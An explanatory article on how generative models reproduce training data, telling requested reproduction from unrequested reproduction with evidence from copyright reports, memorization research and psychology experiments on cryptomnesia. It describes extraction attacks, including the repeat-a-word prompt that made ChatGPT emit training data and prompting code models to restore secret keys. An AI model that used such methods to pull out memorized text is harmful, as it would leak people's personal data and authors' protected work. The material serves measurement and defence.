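# Unrequested reproduction of training data by generative models, and how to tell it from requested reproduction

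## What is the difference between requested and unrequested reproduction?

Generative models are programs that produce text, images or music after training on very large collections of human work. Most of their output matches no single item in those collections, but some of it repeats an existing item, such as a poem, a news paragraph or a stretch of code, word for word or nearly so. This is requested reproduction if the user asked for that item, for example by naming a poem and its author. It is unrequested reproduction if the user asked for something else, usually something new, and got the existing item anyway. The two outputs can be identical, so telling them apart requires looking at the request as well as the output.

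### How a passage comes out whole

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training software feeds it text in units called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens a little more likely. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a May 2025 report by the U.S. Copyright Office, uses a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* as an example. Training on that sentence makes "people" a bit more likely after "there are few", and does the same for each later word in the sentence.

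The model generates text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the model runs again. After "Harry", for example, both "Potter" and "Truman" have some probability. Many systems pick at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Others always pick the most likely token.

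A text can usually continue in many reasonable ways, but some passages have in effect only one continuation. In a test that the U.S. Copyright Office cites, Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 model the first word of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The model assigned "green" a probability of 20% and each later word a probability of more than 90%. It had learned the quotation itself, since general knowledge of English would hardly predict those words in a sentence that means nothing.

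The same thing can happen over hundreds of pages. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) start a larger Llama model on the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". At each step, the next token of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has an enormous probability. They compare such a distribution to a loaded die that comes up three 95% of the time. In earlier work with colleagues, they had used a short snippet from the book's opening to generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The model can reproduce the book without looking up a file because the book's next token is the most likely one at nearly every position.

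A model can't necessarily reproduce a text just because it was trained on it. When Lemley and Cooper tried the procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which the developer had also used for training, the model produced a plausible monologue that had the hero's name right but didn't match the book's text. A model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appears repeatedly in its training data, but nobody can yet say in general which items a model will have stored.

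### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation and retrieval

A model has memorized a training item if its weights hold the item in some form from which it could come back out. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes extraction as a fact about output, meaning that the model actually reproduces the memorized text, usually because somebody designed a prompt for that purpose. Researchers can't read a passage directly off the weights, so they mostly detect memorization by trying to extract it. A long enough match is strong evidence that the model memorized the passage, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it didn't, because another prompt might have worked or a filter in the finished product might have blocked the text.

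The word "regurgitation" is less settled. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) applies it to any exact or near-exact copy of training data in a model's output, whatever the user intended, and treats extraction as the special case in which the user meant to get the copy. Lemley and Cooper, the same Cooper, reserve it for unintentional copying and add that its frequency in language models is poorly understood. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) uses it for text that an attacker has extracted, and coins "non-adversarial reproduction" for copying under everyday prompts. Regurgitation rates in two papers may therefore measure opposite things. The broad sense is the most practical because it identifies the weights as the source of the text and lets the user's intent be described separately.

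Copied text can also appear in an answer without any memorization. Many chatbots search the web while answering. The model writes a query, and the system sends it to a search engine and adds the text of the top results to the model's prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office describes how Anthropic's assistant Claude can answer a question about the 2024 Emmy awards this way, with the full text of articles from CBS, Billboard and others in its prompt. If the answer repeats a sentence from one of those articles, that sentence is a retrieval copy. A chatbot can also copy text that the user typed in. Cooper gives the example of a prompt consisting of "Repeat after me" and the first line of *Harry Potter*. A chatbot can comply just by following the instruction, even if it has not memorized the line.

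A reader who sees only the finished text can't tell whether a model copied a passage from a retrieved document or from memorized training data. In January 2026 the *New York Times* ran freelance critic Alex Preston's review of the novel *Watching Over Her*. According to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*, a reader noticed similarities to a review that the *Guardian* had published the previous August, and Preston admitted that he had used an AI tool on his draft and missed the overlapping language. FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) quotes both reviews. The *Guardian* called the book "a song of love to a country of contradictions", and the *Times* called it "a love song to a country of contradictions".

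The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* infers from the near-identical sentences that the tool went online and copied them from the *Guardian*. That is probably right, because the *Guardian* review was only about five months old and a model's training data tends to end some months before its release. The inference should rest on these dates, since a model that had memorized the review could also have produced near-identical sentences. The tool's search log would settle the matter, and rerunning the same model with web search switched off would help. The distinction matters because, as the trade outlet PPC Land points out, copying from the weights is a problem with the model and its training data, while copying from a fetched page is a problem with the crawler, the search index and the product built on them.

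### Asked for or not, copied or not

Leaving aside the origin of the text, we can classify every exchange with a model by whether the user asked for an existing item and whether the output reproduces one. Wordsworth's poem about daffodils, long in the public domain, can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Output reproduces an existing item | Output reproduces no existing item |
|---|---|---|
| User asked for an existing item | Requested reproduction: the user asks for "I Wandered Lonely as a Cloud" and gets it | Failed request: the model garbles the poem, or declines to recite it |
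| User asked for something else | Unrequested reproduction: the user asks for a new poem about spring flowers, and one stanza is Wordsworth's | New work: the user asks for a new poem about spring flowers and gets one |

Requests for a text often fail, at least with small models. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) gave models the title and author of public-domain books and poems and asked for the text. They counted a request as successful when the model produced more than half of the first 50 words in the right order. Tulu3-8B, a chat model with eight billion weights, succeeded 28% of the time. Larger models tend to memorize more, so we can't infer the success rate of the best current systems from this figure. Because requests can fail, a study has to record both whether a text was requested and whether the model reproduced it.

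Chen and colleagues note that deliberate quotation and unintentional copying arise from the same memorization. If a model has memorized a stanza by Wordsworth, it can reproduce the stanza when a user asks for it or when a user asks for an original poem. Inspecting the model would not show which had happened.

In the column headings, "reproduces" means that the output closely matches a particular earlier item. Merely having a familiar subject doesn't count. Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss pictures that ChatGPT made of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is recognizable, but no such picture existed in the training data, so they class the images as new combinations of things the model had learned. The character may still raise a copyright question. The outputs in the left-hand column are not necessarily offenses, since a model can regurgitate the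 alphabetical list of the fifty U.S. states, which nobody owns, or a text that its developer has licensed.

### Whether the user meant harm is a separate question

Public argument has mostly been about whether the user was trying to draw out training data. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft and presented long passages of its articles that GPT-4 had output when given their openings. OpenAI replied, in statements that Cooper and Grimmelmann quote, that this was "misuse" and "not typical or allowed user activity". That reply addresses the user's purpose but not whether the user asked for a particular item, which is a separate question.

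Whether a user requested a text is separate from whether the user was attacking the model. A person who types "Tell me Lincoln's Gettysburg Address" is not attacking the model and gets the text they requested. Chen and colleagues use that prompt as an example of quotation that a model should be able to provide. In a 2023 attack recounted by PPC Land, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word indefinitely, until it dropped out of its usual dialogue and emitted training data at 150 times the normal rate. Their purpose was hostile in the security researcher's sense, but they had named no document and could not have known which ones would appear. The *Times*'s prompts were aimed at particular articles, however one describes their purpose. Preston was not trying to extract anything and had not asked for the *Guardian*'s sentences.

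Some prompts are hard to classify even after asking both questions. When researchers looking for memorized pictures typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into the image generator Stable Diffusion, it produced a grainy but unmistakable copy of a photograph from its training set. But the prompt did not mention any photograph, and a user who wanted a new portrait of her could have typed the same name.

Readers can misinterpret a study if they confuse whether a prompt is an attack with whether it requests existing text. Aerni and colleagues define a benign prompt as one that serves a realistic task and wasn't designed to extract training data. A request for the Gettysburg Address fits this definition, so a rate of copying under benign prompts excludes attacks but can still include requested recitation. This hardly matters for the tasks they wrote themselves, such as a travel blog post about Rwanda,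 since the user plainly wants new text. It could matter more for the real chat logs they also examined, where some people presumably wanted lyrics or famous speeches.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) bases its distinction much more closely on what the user requested. A user who types "print the following" and gets a protected work has caused the copying. A "blameless" user has done nothing to induce copying and should have some assurance that it won't happen. Cohen is concerned with fault, though, and the category is slightly narrower than users who didn't ask for a copy, because it excludes users who bring one about "subconsciously". For example, someone who puts a half-remembered lyric into a prompt for a new song and gets the rest of the lyric back has not asked for the old song, but may not count as blameless.

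### Who is affected, and why one total misleads

People who request a poem by name know that somebody else wrote it, but those who request a new poem have no such warning and may publish the result as their own. Cohen argues that users have no feasible, general way to check whether an output infringes, while copyright law generally holds them liable regardless of what they knew. Preston wrote no more reviews for the *Times* after his sixth, which contained phrases by the *Guardian*'s critic Christobel Kent. Unrequested reproduction also affects original authors like Kent, whose phrases appeared in another newspaper under Preston's name.

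Reproduction also affects people who may never have written for publication or used a chatbot. Carlini and colleagues confirmed more than 600 verbatim training samples in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and PPC Land notes that some of them contained personal contact details. The distinction between requested and unrequested reproduction matters less for these people, because a leaked telephone number harms them whether or not the user was looking for it.

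The distinction between requested and unrequested reproduction matters a good deal for nearly every other purpose, and a single count of "matches" hides it. Suppose two chatbots each produce 100 long matches with published text per million conversations. For the first chatbot, 95 of the matches are prayers, anthems and speeches that users asked for. For the second, 95 appear inside cover letters and bedtime stories that users believed to be new. Only the second chatbot's developer has a serious problem with unrequested copying, even though the rates are equal.

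Changes in the total over time mislead in the same way. If a developer blocks the model from reciting poems, the total will fall even if the model copies bedtime stories as often as before. If the developer turns on web search, the total may rise with no change in what the model has memorized. The parties to the *Times* lawsuit now argue from counts of verbatim output in ChatGPT logs, so the kinds of output counted matter as much as the total.

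To estimate how often people who want something new receive a copy, researchers have to divide the number of unrequested matches by the number of conversations in which someone asked for something new. Dividing by all conversations, including those in which someone only wanted a fact looked up or a spreadsheet formula fixed, can make the risk to a novelist or songwriter look much smaller than it is.

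## How have psychologists measured copying that people do not notice?

To count unrequested copies, a researcher has to know what was requested and what the copier had already encountered. Both can be hard to establish for a chatbot, because its training data may be secret and its users' requests may be vague. Psychologists who study memory can establish both more easily because they write the instructions and record what participants say and hear. Since 1989, they have used such experiments to study cryptomnesia, in which a person produces a remembered idea while believing it is new.

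Alan Brown, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, and his student Dana Murphy ran the first such experiments. Their definition of cryptomnesia, which the French scientific thesaurus Loterre quotes, covers items that a person believes to be "totally original, or at least original within the present context". Most of the experiments concern the second, weaker belief. Someone who adds tennis to a list of sports, for example, believes only that nobody else in the room has said it yet.

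### One memory, two requests

The psychologist Adam Grant describes Brown and Murphy's three-stage experiment in a newspaper article excerpted on SMU's *Wall Street Journal* page. First, people in groups of four took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes or four-legged animals, until each person had contributed four items to each category. In the recall task, each person then wrote down the items they had contributed. Finally, in the new-idea task, each person wrote four more items per category and had to avoid everything that anyone, including themselves, had said.

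Suppose that Ann says "rowing" in the first stage. If she writes it in the recall task, she has done what the experimenter asked, but if she writes it in the new-idea task, she has made an error, even though the word and the memory behind it are the same. This design suits the problem of requested and unrequested reproduction because the experimenter gives both requests to the same person about the same material, so nobody has to guess afterwards what the request was.

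Ben can make two kinds of error. He can offer "rowing" as a new idea, which is like a user asking for a new poem and getting one of Wordsworth's. He can also list "rowing" among his own contributions in the recall task, which is more like a user asking for a poem by Wordsworth and getting one by Coleridge. Both errors count as unrequested reproduction, but only the first involves a request for something new.

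### How often people copied

Most participants copied at least once, 75% in the recall task and 70% in the new-idea task, according to the psychologist Ronald Kellogg in *The Psychology of Writing*, which The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes. Nearly all the copied items came from other people. In Grant's article, 71% of participants repeated another member's item in the new-idea task and only 8% repeated one of their own. Participants usually copied the person who had spoken just before them.

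The rate per answer was much lower. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) puts it at 3 to 9%, and Elliman (2009), in *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism*, gives 9% for the new-idea task, where it was highest. Each participant wrote sixteen answers in that task, so a 9% rate means about 1.4 copies per person. If every answer carried the same independent risk, 78% of people would copy at least once, which is not far from what Brown and Murphy observed. Similarly, a chatbot with a low rate of copying per answer can still give copied text to most of the people who use it often.

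Some repetition is coincidence. Because the number of well-known sports is limited, a person who has completely forgotten that somebody said "tennis" may still think of it. Elliman reports that Brown and Murphy found more copying than chance would produce in all three stages, including the first, when people were listening to one another. So not every repeated item was a coincidence, but the comparison with chance doesn't identify which ones were.

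*In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (Tenpenny and colleagues, 1998) describes a better way to deal with obvious answers. The researchers asked people for truly original material, using made-up items for some categories and real ones for others. Participants repeated the real items at an above-chance rate but did not repeat the made-up ones. They still retained some trace of the made-up items, because having seen them before made them easier to identify in a perceptual test. Tenpenny and colleagues suggest that inadvertent copying may be rare when people try to produce something truly original.

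This objection is important because novelists and songwriters try to invent something rather than add to a list of fruit. It may not be decisive, because a made-up animal is also more distinctive than a horse, and people may recognize it more easily as someone else's. But it is a good reason not to treat 9% as the rate at which people copy in creative work.

Another problem is that Brown and Murphy made everyone fill all the spaces, so a participant who could remember only three of their own sports still had to write a fourth. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that people in this position may knowingly write down someone else's answer, which isn't cryptomnesia. Their own participants worked in pairs to name members of eight categories. Even though they could leave blanks in the recall test, 5.7% of their answers came from their partner's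 list a day later and 13.4% a week later.

The rise over the week agrees with Brown and Halliday (1991), who added a week's delay to the original design. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, Marsh and Bower (1993) observed substantially more copying than Brown and Murphy had, using a different task. People took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in four letter puzzles, then recalled their own words and found new ones. Kellogg adds that Brown and Murphy's participants copied more in writing than in speech. The human rate of unnoticed copying therefore varies with the conditions, as a language model's rate varies with the prompt.

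### Improving someone else's idea

People who end up in plagiarism disputes have usually worked on the idea after hearing it. Stark, Perfect and Newstead added this step to the design in 2005. Their participants sat in groups of four and thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. Right afterwards, they improved a quarter of the ideas, formed mental images of another quarter, encountered another quarter again without doing anything to it, and did not return to the rest.

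When people later tried to recall their own ideas, they were much more likely to claim someone else's idea if they had improved it. Forming an image of the idea had no such effect. Summarizing the experiments that followed, Perfect and Stark (2012) report in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* that improving an idea once can triple the number of copies in the recall task, and improving it twice can multiply the number by up to thirteen. The multiples are this large partly because people seldom claim ideas they have not worked on.

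Stark, Perfect and Newstead tested whether carelessness explained the copying by offering some participants money for avoiding it. According to Elliman, copying fell only slightly. Of those offered money, 75% copied at least once in the recall task and 92% in the new-idea task, and no one earned the reward. The improvement effect also remained.

The Plymouth researchers then tried to find out why improving an idea makes people more likely to copy it. Improved ideas contain more detail, but people who imagined ideas that somebody else had already improved did not copy them more. Personal relevance made no difference either. In 2012, Perfect and Stark tested whether people copy improved ideas because they relate them to their own lives, for example by imagining a brick doorstop painted to match their own hallway. Students improved some ideas for themselves and others for a person over 65. A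 week later, copied ideas made up about 36% of recall answers from either improved set in the first experiment, and about 41% in the second.

The remaining explanation is the mental work of improving an idea. Thinking up an improvement resembles thinking up an idea, and people seem to take a memory of that work as a sign that the idea was theirs. This explanation comes from source-monitoring theory, which describes how people judge where their memories come from. Gingerich and Sullivan consider it the most plausible explanation in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013). It also fits Elliman's own experiment with 37 participants, in which improving a partner's ideas led people to claim them later, but reading them aloud did not.

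Preston and Wegner, in *The Eureka Error*, varied effort separately from thinking. Pairs took turns solving anagrams while doing something unrelated, such as squeezing a handgrip. People claimed more of their partner's solutions as their own when they exerted themselves during a problem and the effort eased as the answer appeared. This effort apparently felt like part of solving the anagram.

### The two errors have different causes

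Improving an idea increases copying in the recall task but not in the new-idea task, where it sometimes reduces copying. People who remember improving an idea have a good clue that it is old, which is all they need to know when asked for something new. In the recall task they also have to know whose idea it was, and remembering that they improved it can lead them to think it was their own.

Perfect and Stark's first experiment in 2012 shows how much the two errors can diverge. The table gives the mean number of copied ideas per person, averaged across the two kinds of improvement.

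| | Ideas left alone | Improved ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Copied in the recall task | 0.26 | 1.36 |
| Copied in the new-idea task | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| Total | 1.49 | 1.92 |

Improvement raised copying in the recall task about fivefold but reduced it in the new-idea task by more than half, so total copying rose only slightly. In the second experiment, improvement again raised copying in the recall task but made no reliable difference to the new-idea task.

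Even the fivefold figure depends on how one counts. As a share of all the ideas people wrote in the recall task, copies only a little more than doubled, from 15.6% to about 36%. The share grew less than the number of copies because working on an idea also helped people recall their own ideas correctly, which raised the total.

Copying in the new-idea task has a different cause. *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors* (Perfect, Field and Jones, 2009) paired each participant with a confederate, an assistant posing as another participant. The two took turns suggesting ideas about health and about the environment. The confederate always gave the same ideas but varied in apparent expertise, claiming to be a master's student in one of the two subjects. Participants then improved half of the ideas before doing both tasks.

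Improving an idea increased copying in the recall task, but the partner's apparent expertise had no effect. In the new-idea task, participants copied more ideas from the subject in which their partner had claimed expertise, and improvement made no difference. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Because each cause affected only one of the two errors, it is hard to argue that both errors are the same failure.

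Elliman describes an experiment by Bink and colleagues in which people heard suggestions for reducing traffic accidents. They later offered 13% of the suggestions as new if they thought town planners had made them, and 8% if they thought students had. In another experiment, Perfect and Stark told people that judges had rated their group's ideas, although the ratings were arbitrary. In the new-idea task, people copied ideas rated "excellent" more often than those rated "satisfactory". In the recall task, the ratings didn't affect copying, which depended on how many improvements people had made to the ideas.

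A test of one error therefore can't replace a test of the other. A person who often confuses their own contributions with a colleague's may still be good at avoiding old ideas when they need a new one. Similarly, we shouldn't expect a study that prompts language models for particular texts to measure how often users who want original work receive a copy. We can't tell from these experiments whether the same two causes operate in models.

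The dissociation may not hold in every medium, even for people. Rainsford (2018), in *Source monitoring in musical tasks*, repeated the design with melodies and did not find it. Improving a melody had no special effect. Just being exposed to it again increased copying, both when people judged which melodies were theirs and when they composed new ones. Rainsford also tried to weaken people's memory of the melodies by playing them two minutes of random notes at two points, but there was no sign that this helped. Rainsford suggests that people learn music mostly through exposure, without the deliberate thinking that leaves clues about where an idea came from. If so, composers can't prevent unnoticed copying by avoiding any particular activity, such as reworking other people's tunes.

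### What comes to mind and what people let through

A count of copied answers doesn't show how many other copied ideas a person thought of and rejected. Before writing an answer, a person has to think of it and then decide whether it fits the instruction. If two people each write three copied ideas, one may have thought of four and rejected one, while the other thought of forty and rejected 37.

Hollins and colleagues separated these steps by having people report everything that came to mind. Their participants worked in pairs, each naming eight items in each of eight categories such as fruit, furniture and weather. A day or a week later, 81 of them came back and received sheets with two columns. Those doing the usual recall task wrote the answers they believed were their own in one column and anything else that occurred to them in the other, including items they recognized as their partner's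 and items they thought neither person had said. The instructions asked them to write down these other items if they came up, but not to search for them.

After a day, people wrote down an average of 35 of their partner's items somewhere on the sheets but put fewer than 3 of them in the column for their own. After a week, they wrote down fewer of their partner's items, about 29, but claimed more than 8 as their own. The share they claimed had risen from roughly 8% to 29%. The partner's ideas came to mind less after a week, but people had become worse at rejecting them. Counting only the claimed items would have wrongly suggested that the partner's ideas came to mind more.

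Asking people to write down every passing thought may change how they remember. Hollins and colleagues admit that they can't fully exclude this, or the possibility that people kept some thoughts to themselves. Their best evidence against a change in memory is that the final answers were similar to those in the earlier experiment with ordinary sheets. With the two-column sheets, 5.2% of the answers that people claimed as their own after a day were their partner's, and 16.0% after a week, compared with 5.7% and 13.4% in the earlier experiment.

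The distinction is useful for chatbots because many have a filter between the model and the user. A fall in visible copying could mean that the model produces less memorized text or that the filter blocks more of it, and the user can't tell which. A researcher with access to the text before and after filtering could compare the two, much as Hollins and colleagues compared their two columns.

They also asked some people to recall their partner's ideas, which earlier studies had almost never done. They used pairs because in a group of four most ideas come from other people, so a participant who can't remember whose an idea was can guess that it was someone else's and usually be right. In their first experiment, 40 students took turns thinking of words that began with given pairs of letters. The students credited their own words to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's words.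 Of the words they wrote down as their partner's, 17.4% were their own, while 6.5% of the words they wrote down as their own were their partner's.

This bias towards giving ideas away arises largely because people remember their own ideas better, so those ideas are more likely to come up whichever person's ideas are requested. That makes it weaker evidence against the view that unnoticed copying is selfish. Hollins and colleagues therefore also measured errors as a share of the ideas from each source, instead of the answers to each request. Participants credited their partner with 11.3% of their own words that they recalled in either task, and credited themselves with 16.9% of their partner's words. The difference was not statistically reliable, so the bias disappears on this measure.

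### Short answers and loose matching

All these experiments are small, and most of the participants were students. They worked in groups of two or four, usually for course credit, and took a test minutes to a week later. A writer may have read the relevant sentence twenty years ago. Over so long a gap, no experimenter would have a record of what the writer had read, which is the main advantage of the laboratory.

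Participants also gave very short answers, mostly single words or ideas of a few words, such as using a brick as a doorstop. They had no opportunity to reproduce a paragraph without noticing, so the experiments don't measure how often people do that.

Finally, the psychologists counted repeated ideas and mostly ignored the wording. In the experiment with pairs of letters, Hollins and colleagues counted "been", "bean" and "beans" as the same answer. A participant who heard "use it as a doorstop" and later wrote "prop the door open with it" would have copied the idea, but a program that searches for long runs of identical words would miss it. Studies of language models mostly use such programs. Comparing a 9% copying rate in the new-idea task with a 9% rate of word-for-word overlap in a chatbot's answers therefore would not show whether people or machines copy more, because the two rates measure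 different things.

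## How can we tell whether a prompt asked for the copied item?

A researcher who reads chat logs has to infer the request from what the user typed. Some users ask for a text by name, some describe roughly what they want, and some paste in a paragraph with no instruction.

### A scale of requests

Suppose a model's answer contains the first stanza of Wordsworth's poem about daffodils. The table lists six prompts that could have led to it, ordered from the most explicit request to no request.

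| Kind of prompt | Example | Did the user ask for the stanza? |
|---|---|---|
| Order to recite | "Recite 'I Wandered Lonely as a Cloud' word for word." | Yes |
| Named work | "Explain why 'I Wandered Lonely as a Cloud' is so popular." | Judges may disagree |
| Supplied opening | "I wandered lonely as a cloud", with no instruction | Judges may disagree |
| Description of the content | "Write a poem in which a lonely walker finds daffodils by a lake and remembers them at home." | Judges may disagree |
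| Topic only | "Write a poem about spring flowers." | No |
| No prompt | The model starts writing from nothing | No |

Naming a work shows that the user had it in mind, but not that they wanted its text. A user who asks for an essay about a poem probably expects some quotation, since such essays normally quote a few lines, but perhaps not the whole poem. Someone who asks for a song's guitar chords may or may not expect the lyrics too.

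A person who types the first line of a poem may want to read the rest or may want something new that starts the same way. The length of the opening helps us tell which. Someone might type six words from a half-forgotten memory, but a person who pastes in three paragraphs of a newspaper article is probably not trying to write a new one.

When a prompt only describes the copied item, whether it asked for that item depends on whether the user had an existing work in mind. People often describe a poem because they have forgotten its title, and then Wordsworth's text is what they wanted. The more unusual details the description contains, the more likely it is that the user was thinking of an existing work, but a judge who sees only the prompt can't be sure.

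Some prompts, such as "Give me a famous quote", ask for an existing item without saying which one. The quotation that comes back is a requested reproduction even though the model chose it. Other prompts make sense only in context. A user who types "another one" may have just received a new limerick or the text of a psalm, so a judge has to read the whole conversation, along with any hidden instructions from the app's developer.

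### Subtracting what the prompt contains

Disagreements about what users meant have led researchers to look for tests that a computer can apply. The simplest is to check whether the user typed in the copied words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show that without this check, copying from the prompt can look like memorization. They gave the chat model OLMo 2 32B Instruct the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries and told it to repeat them exactly. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after its training data ended, because it was copying from the prompt in both cases.

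We can correct for this by subtracting the longest run of words that the prompt and the output share (the "longest common substring"). The first stanza of Wordsworth's poem has 39 words. If the user typed the six-word opening line, that leaves 33 words that the prompt didn't supply. If the user pasted in the whole stanza and asked for it back, no words remain. The comparison should cover all the text the model received while answering, including any web pages the system fetched, so that it also removes text copied from those pages.

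The subtraction works badly when a prompt contains scattered words from the text. Suppose a user asks for six lines that use the words "cloud", "vales", "hills", "crowd", "host" and "daffodils" in that order. The longest run this list shares with the stanza is one word, so the subtraction would attribute 38 of the 39 words to the model, although the user had supplied much of the poem's outline.

### Comparing the length of the prompt with the length of the copy

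Another approach is to ask whether the prompt was long enough to have carried the copied text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose a measure based on this idea. Their adversarial compression ratio is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly that text:

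ACR = length of the text ÷ length of the shortest successful prompt

Under one test, a text counts as memorized if a prompt with fewer tokens than the text can make the model reproduce it. If a four-token prompt produces a twelve-token text, the reasoning is that the model's weights must have held the rest.

A computer searches for the shortest prompt by trial and error. It starts with five random tokens and keeps changing them to make the target text more likely. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish. For "To be or not to be, that is the question", which has 12 tokens, Schwarzschild and colleagues found a four-token prompt, "urgesTOBE quote!". The ratio is 12 ÷ 4 = 3, so the line counts as memorized.

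That prompt contains the words "to be", however, and Cooper and colleagues point out that the search does not prevent such hints. They tried the method on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Llama 2 13B, the model they used, was trained. They found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. The model could not have memorized the remark, but the prompt contained many of its words, including "allowed", "worst", "possible" and "scenario".

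Cooper and colleagues used a looser test than Schwarzschild and colleagues, who required the model to output the exact text when it always picks the most likely token. Cooper and colleagues required only an average probability of at least 90% per token, which guarantees only about a 9% chance of producing the whole 23-token remark. A ratio barely above 1 is also weak evidence. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each word it shares with the target, though they have not tested this. If just two of the shared words each added one token, Brunson's ratio would fall to 23 ÷ 24, below 1.

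The compression ratio describes the model, since no user would type the prompts that the search finds. For a real request, we could divide the length of the copy by the length of the prompt, but that ratio wouldn't show whether the user asked for the copy. "Tell me Lincoln's Gettysburg Address" has five words and the speech has about 270, so the ratio is about 54. If "Write a poem about spring flowers", which has six words, produces Wordsworth's 39-word stanza, the ratio is 6.5. Both ratios are well above 1, so the model supplied the wording in both cases, but only the first user asked for an existing text.

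A high ratio doesn't always indicate memorization, either. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that a chat model can answer "count from 1 to 1000" with a very long, entirely predictable output. They set such cases aside because they focus mainly on creative works.

### What would have happened without the work?

Cohen uses a thought experiment to decide whether a user caused the copying, based on a practice in copyright law called a clean room. A company that wants to build something compatible with a rival's product gives its engineers a description of what the product does but never lets them see it. If the result resembles the original, it counts as independent creation, because the engineers had nothing to copy from.

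For a chatbot, the clean room is an imaginary version of the model, trained on the same data minus one work and everything derived from it. Cohen supposes that the user behaves the same way with this model. The user is "β-blameless" if the finished text would closely resemble the missing work with a probability of at most β, a small number that the user can choose. Strictly, this has to hold for every copyrighted work. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of one in a million or even one in a billion.

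A user who pastes in a chapter of *Harry Potter* and asks for it back would get the chapter from the clean-room model too, so this user is not blameless. Someone who asks for a story about a school would almost certainly get something else from that model. The definition also accounts for what users know from elsewhere. If a user remembers a novel well and keeps correcting the model until its draft matches, the same process would lead the clean-room model to reproduce the novel too.

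Read literally, though, the definition also clears users who ask for a text by name. A model that had never encountered *Harry Potter* couldn't recite its first chapter, even if asked directly. A user who typed only that request would therefore be blameless in Cohen's formal sense, despite having asked for the copy. Like the subtraction and the length comparison, the clean-room test helps show whether the words came from the user or the model, but it doesn't show what the user wanted.

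The clean-room test is also hard to use. For each work in question, someone would have to train a new model without that work and then predict how the user would have behaved with that model. Cohen acknowledges that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless.

### How a description can bring out the exact words

Cohen also proves that a prompt can make a model reproduce a work's exact wording without containing any of it. Copyright protects an author's expression of ideas but not the ideas themselves. Cohen's example is Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* One could describe its ideas as rhymed advice about getting on in life, coping with loneliness and taking charge of one's actions, and someone who had never read the book could easily ask for a poem like that.

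The proof constructs a training method that guarantees copying. The method trains a model in the ordinary way and also builds a lookup table that pairs a description of each work's ideas with the work's full text. If a prompt matches a description, the model outputs the text.

A model with a lookup table can unsurprisingly copy, but Cohen shows that copying can survive even a method designed to prevent it. The method, by Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak, splits the training data in two and trains a separate model on each half. It then combines the models by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each possible output and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. This normally helps because a work that appears in only one half should get a very low probability from the model trained on the other.

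Suppose that Dr. Seuss's book is in the first half and the user describes its ideas. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The first model finds the description in its table. It gives the book a probability of 1 and every other text a probability of 0.
2. The second model has never encountered the book and gives it a tiny probability, say 10⁻⁵⁰.
3. The smaller of the two numbers is 10⁻⁵⁰ for the book and 0 for everything else.
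4. The book is the only output left, so rescaling raises its probability from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 1.

The combined model outputs the book every time. The proof requires that no other work in the training data has the same ideas and that the second model gives every text a nonzero probability. It shows that a user who supplies only ideas can still get somebody else's wording. It can't be used to estimate how often real chatbots copy from descriptions, because their developers don't build them around such a table.

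In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* (2024), Luxi He and colleagues found that image models also drew well-known characters from descriptions that never named them. Two generic keywords, for a video game and a plumber, were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario. A user who typed them may have been thinking of Mario or may have wanted a new character with the same job. As with the pictures of Darth Vader, the model copies the character's design but not necessarily a particular picture.

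### Deliberate and accidental leaks in code

Researchers can write the prompts themselves, so they know what was requested. Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025) did this with models that write code in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*. Such models can leak email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys, which programs use like passwords, from the code they were trained on. They call a leak "malicious" if an attacker who knows part of the training data looks for the secret, and "unintentional" if it appears without the user seeking it.

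Rabin and colleagues simulated attackers by taking pieces of code from the training data, removing the sensitive item and prompting the model to restore it. They simulated ordinary users by giving the model programming and mathematics exercises, such as converting units, and then searched the answers for sensitive items from the training data. They tested two successive releases of the model OLMo-7B, trained on different versions of the same public dataset.

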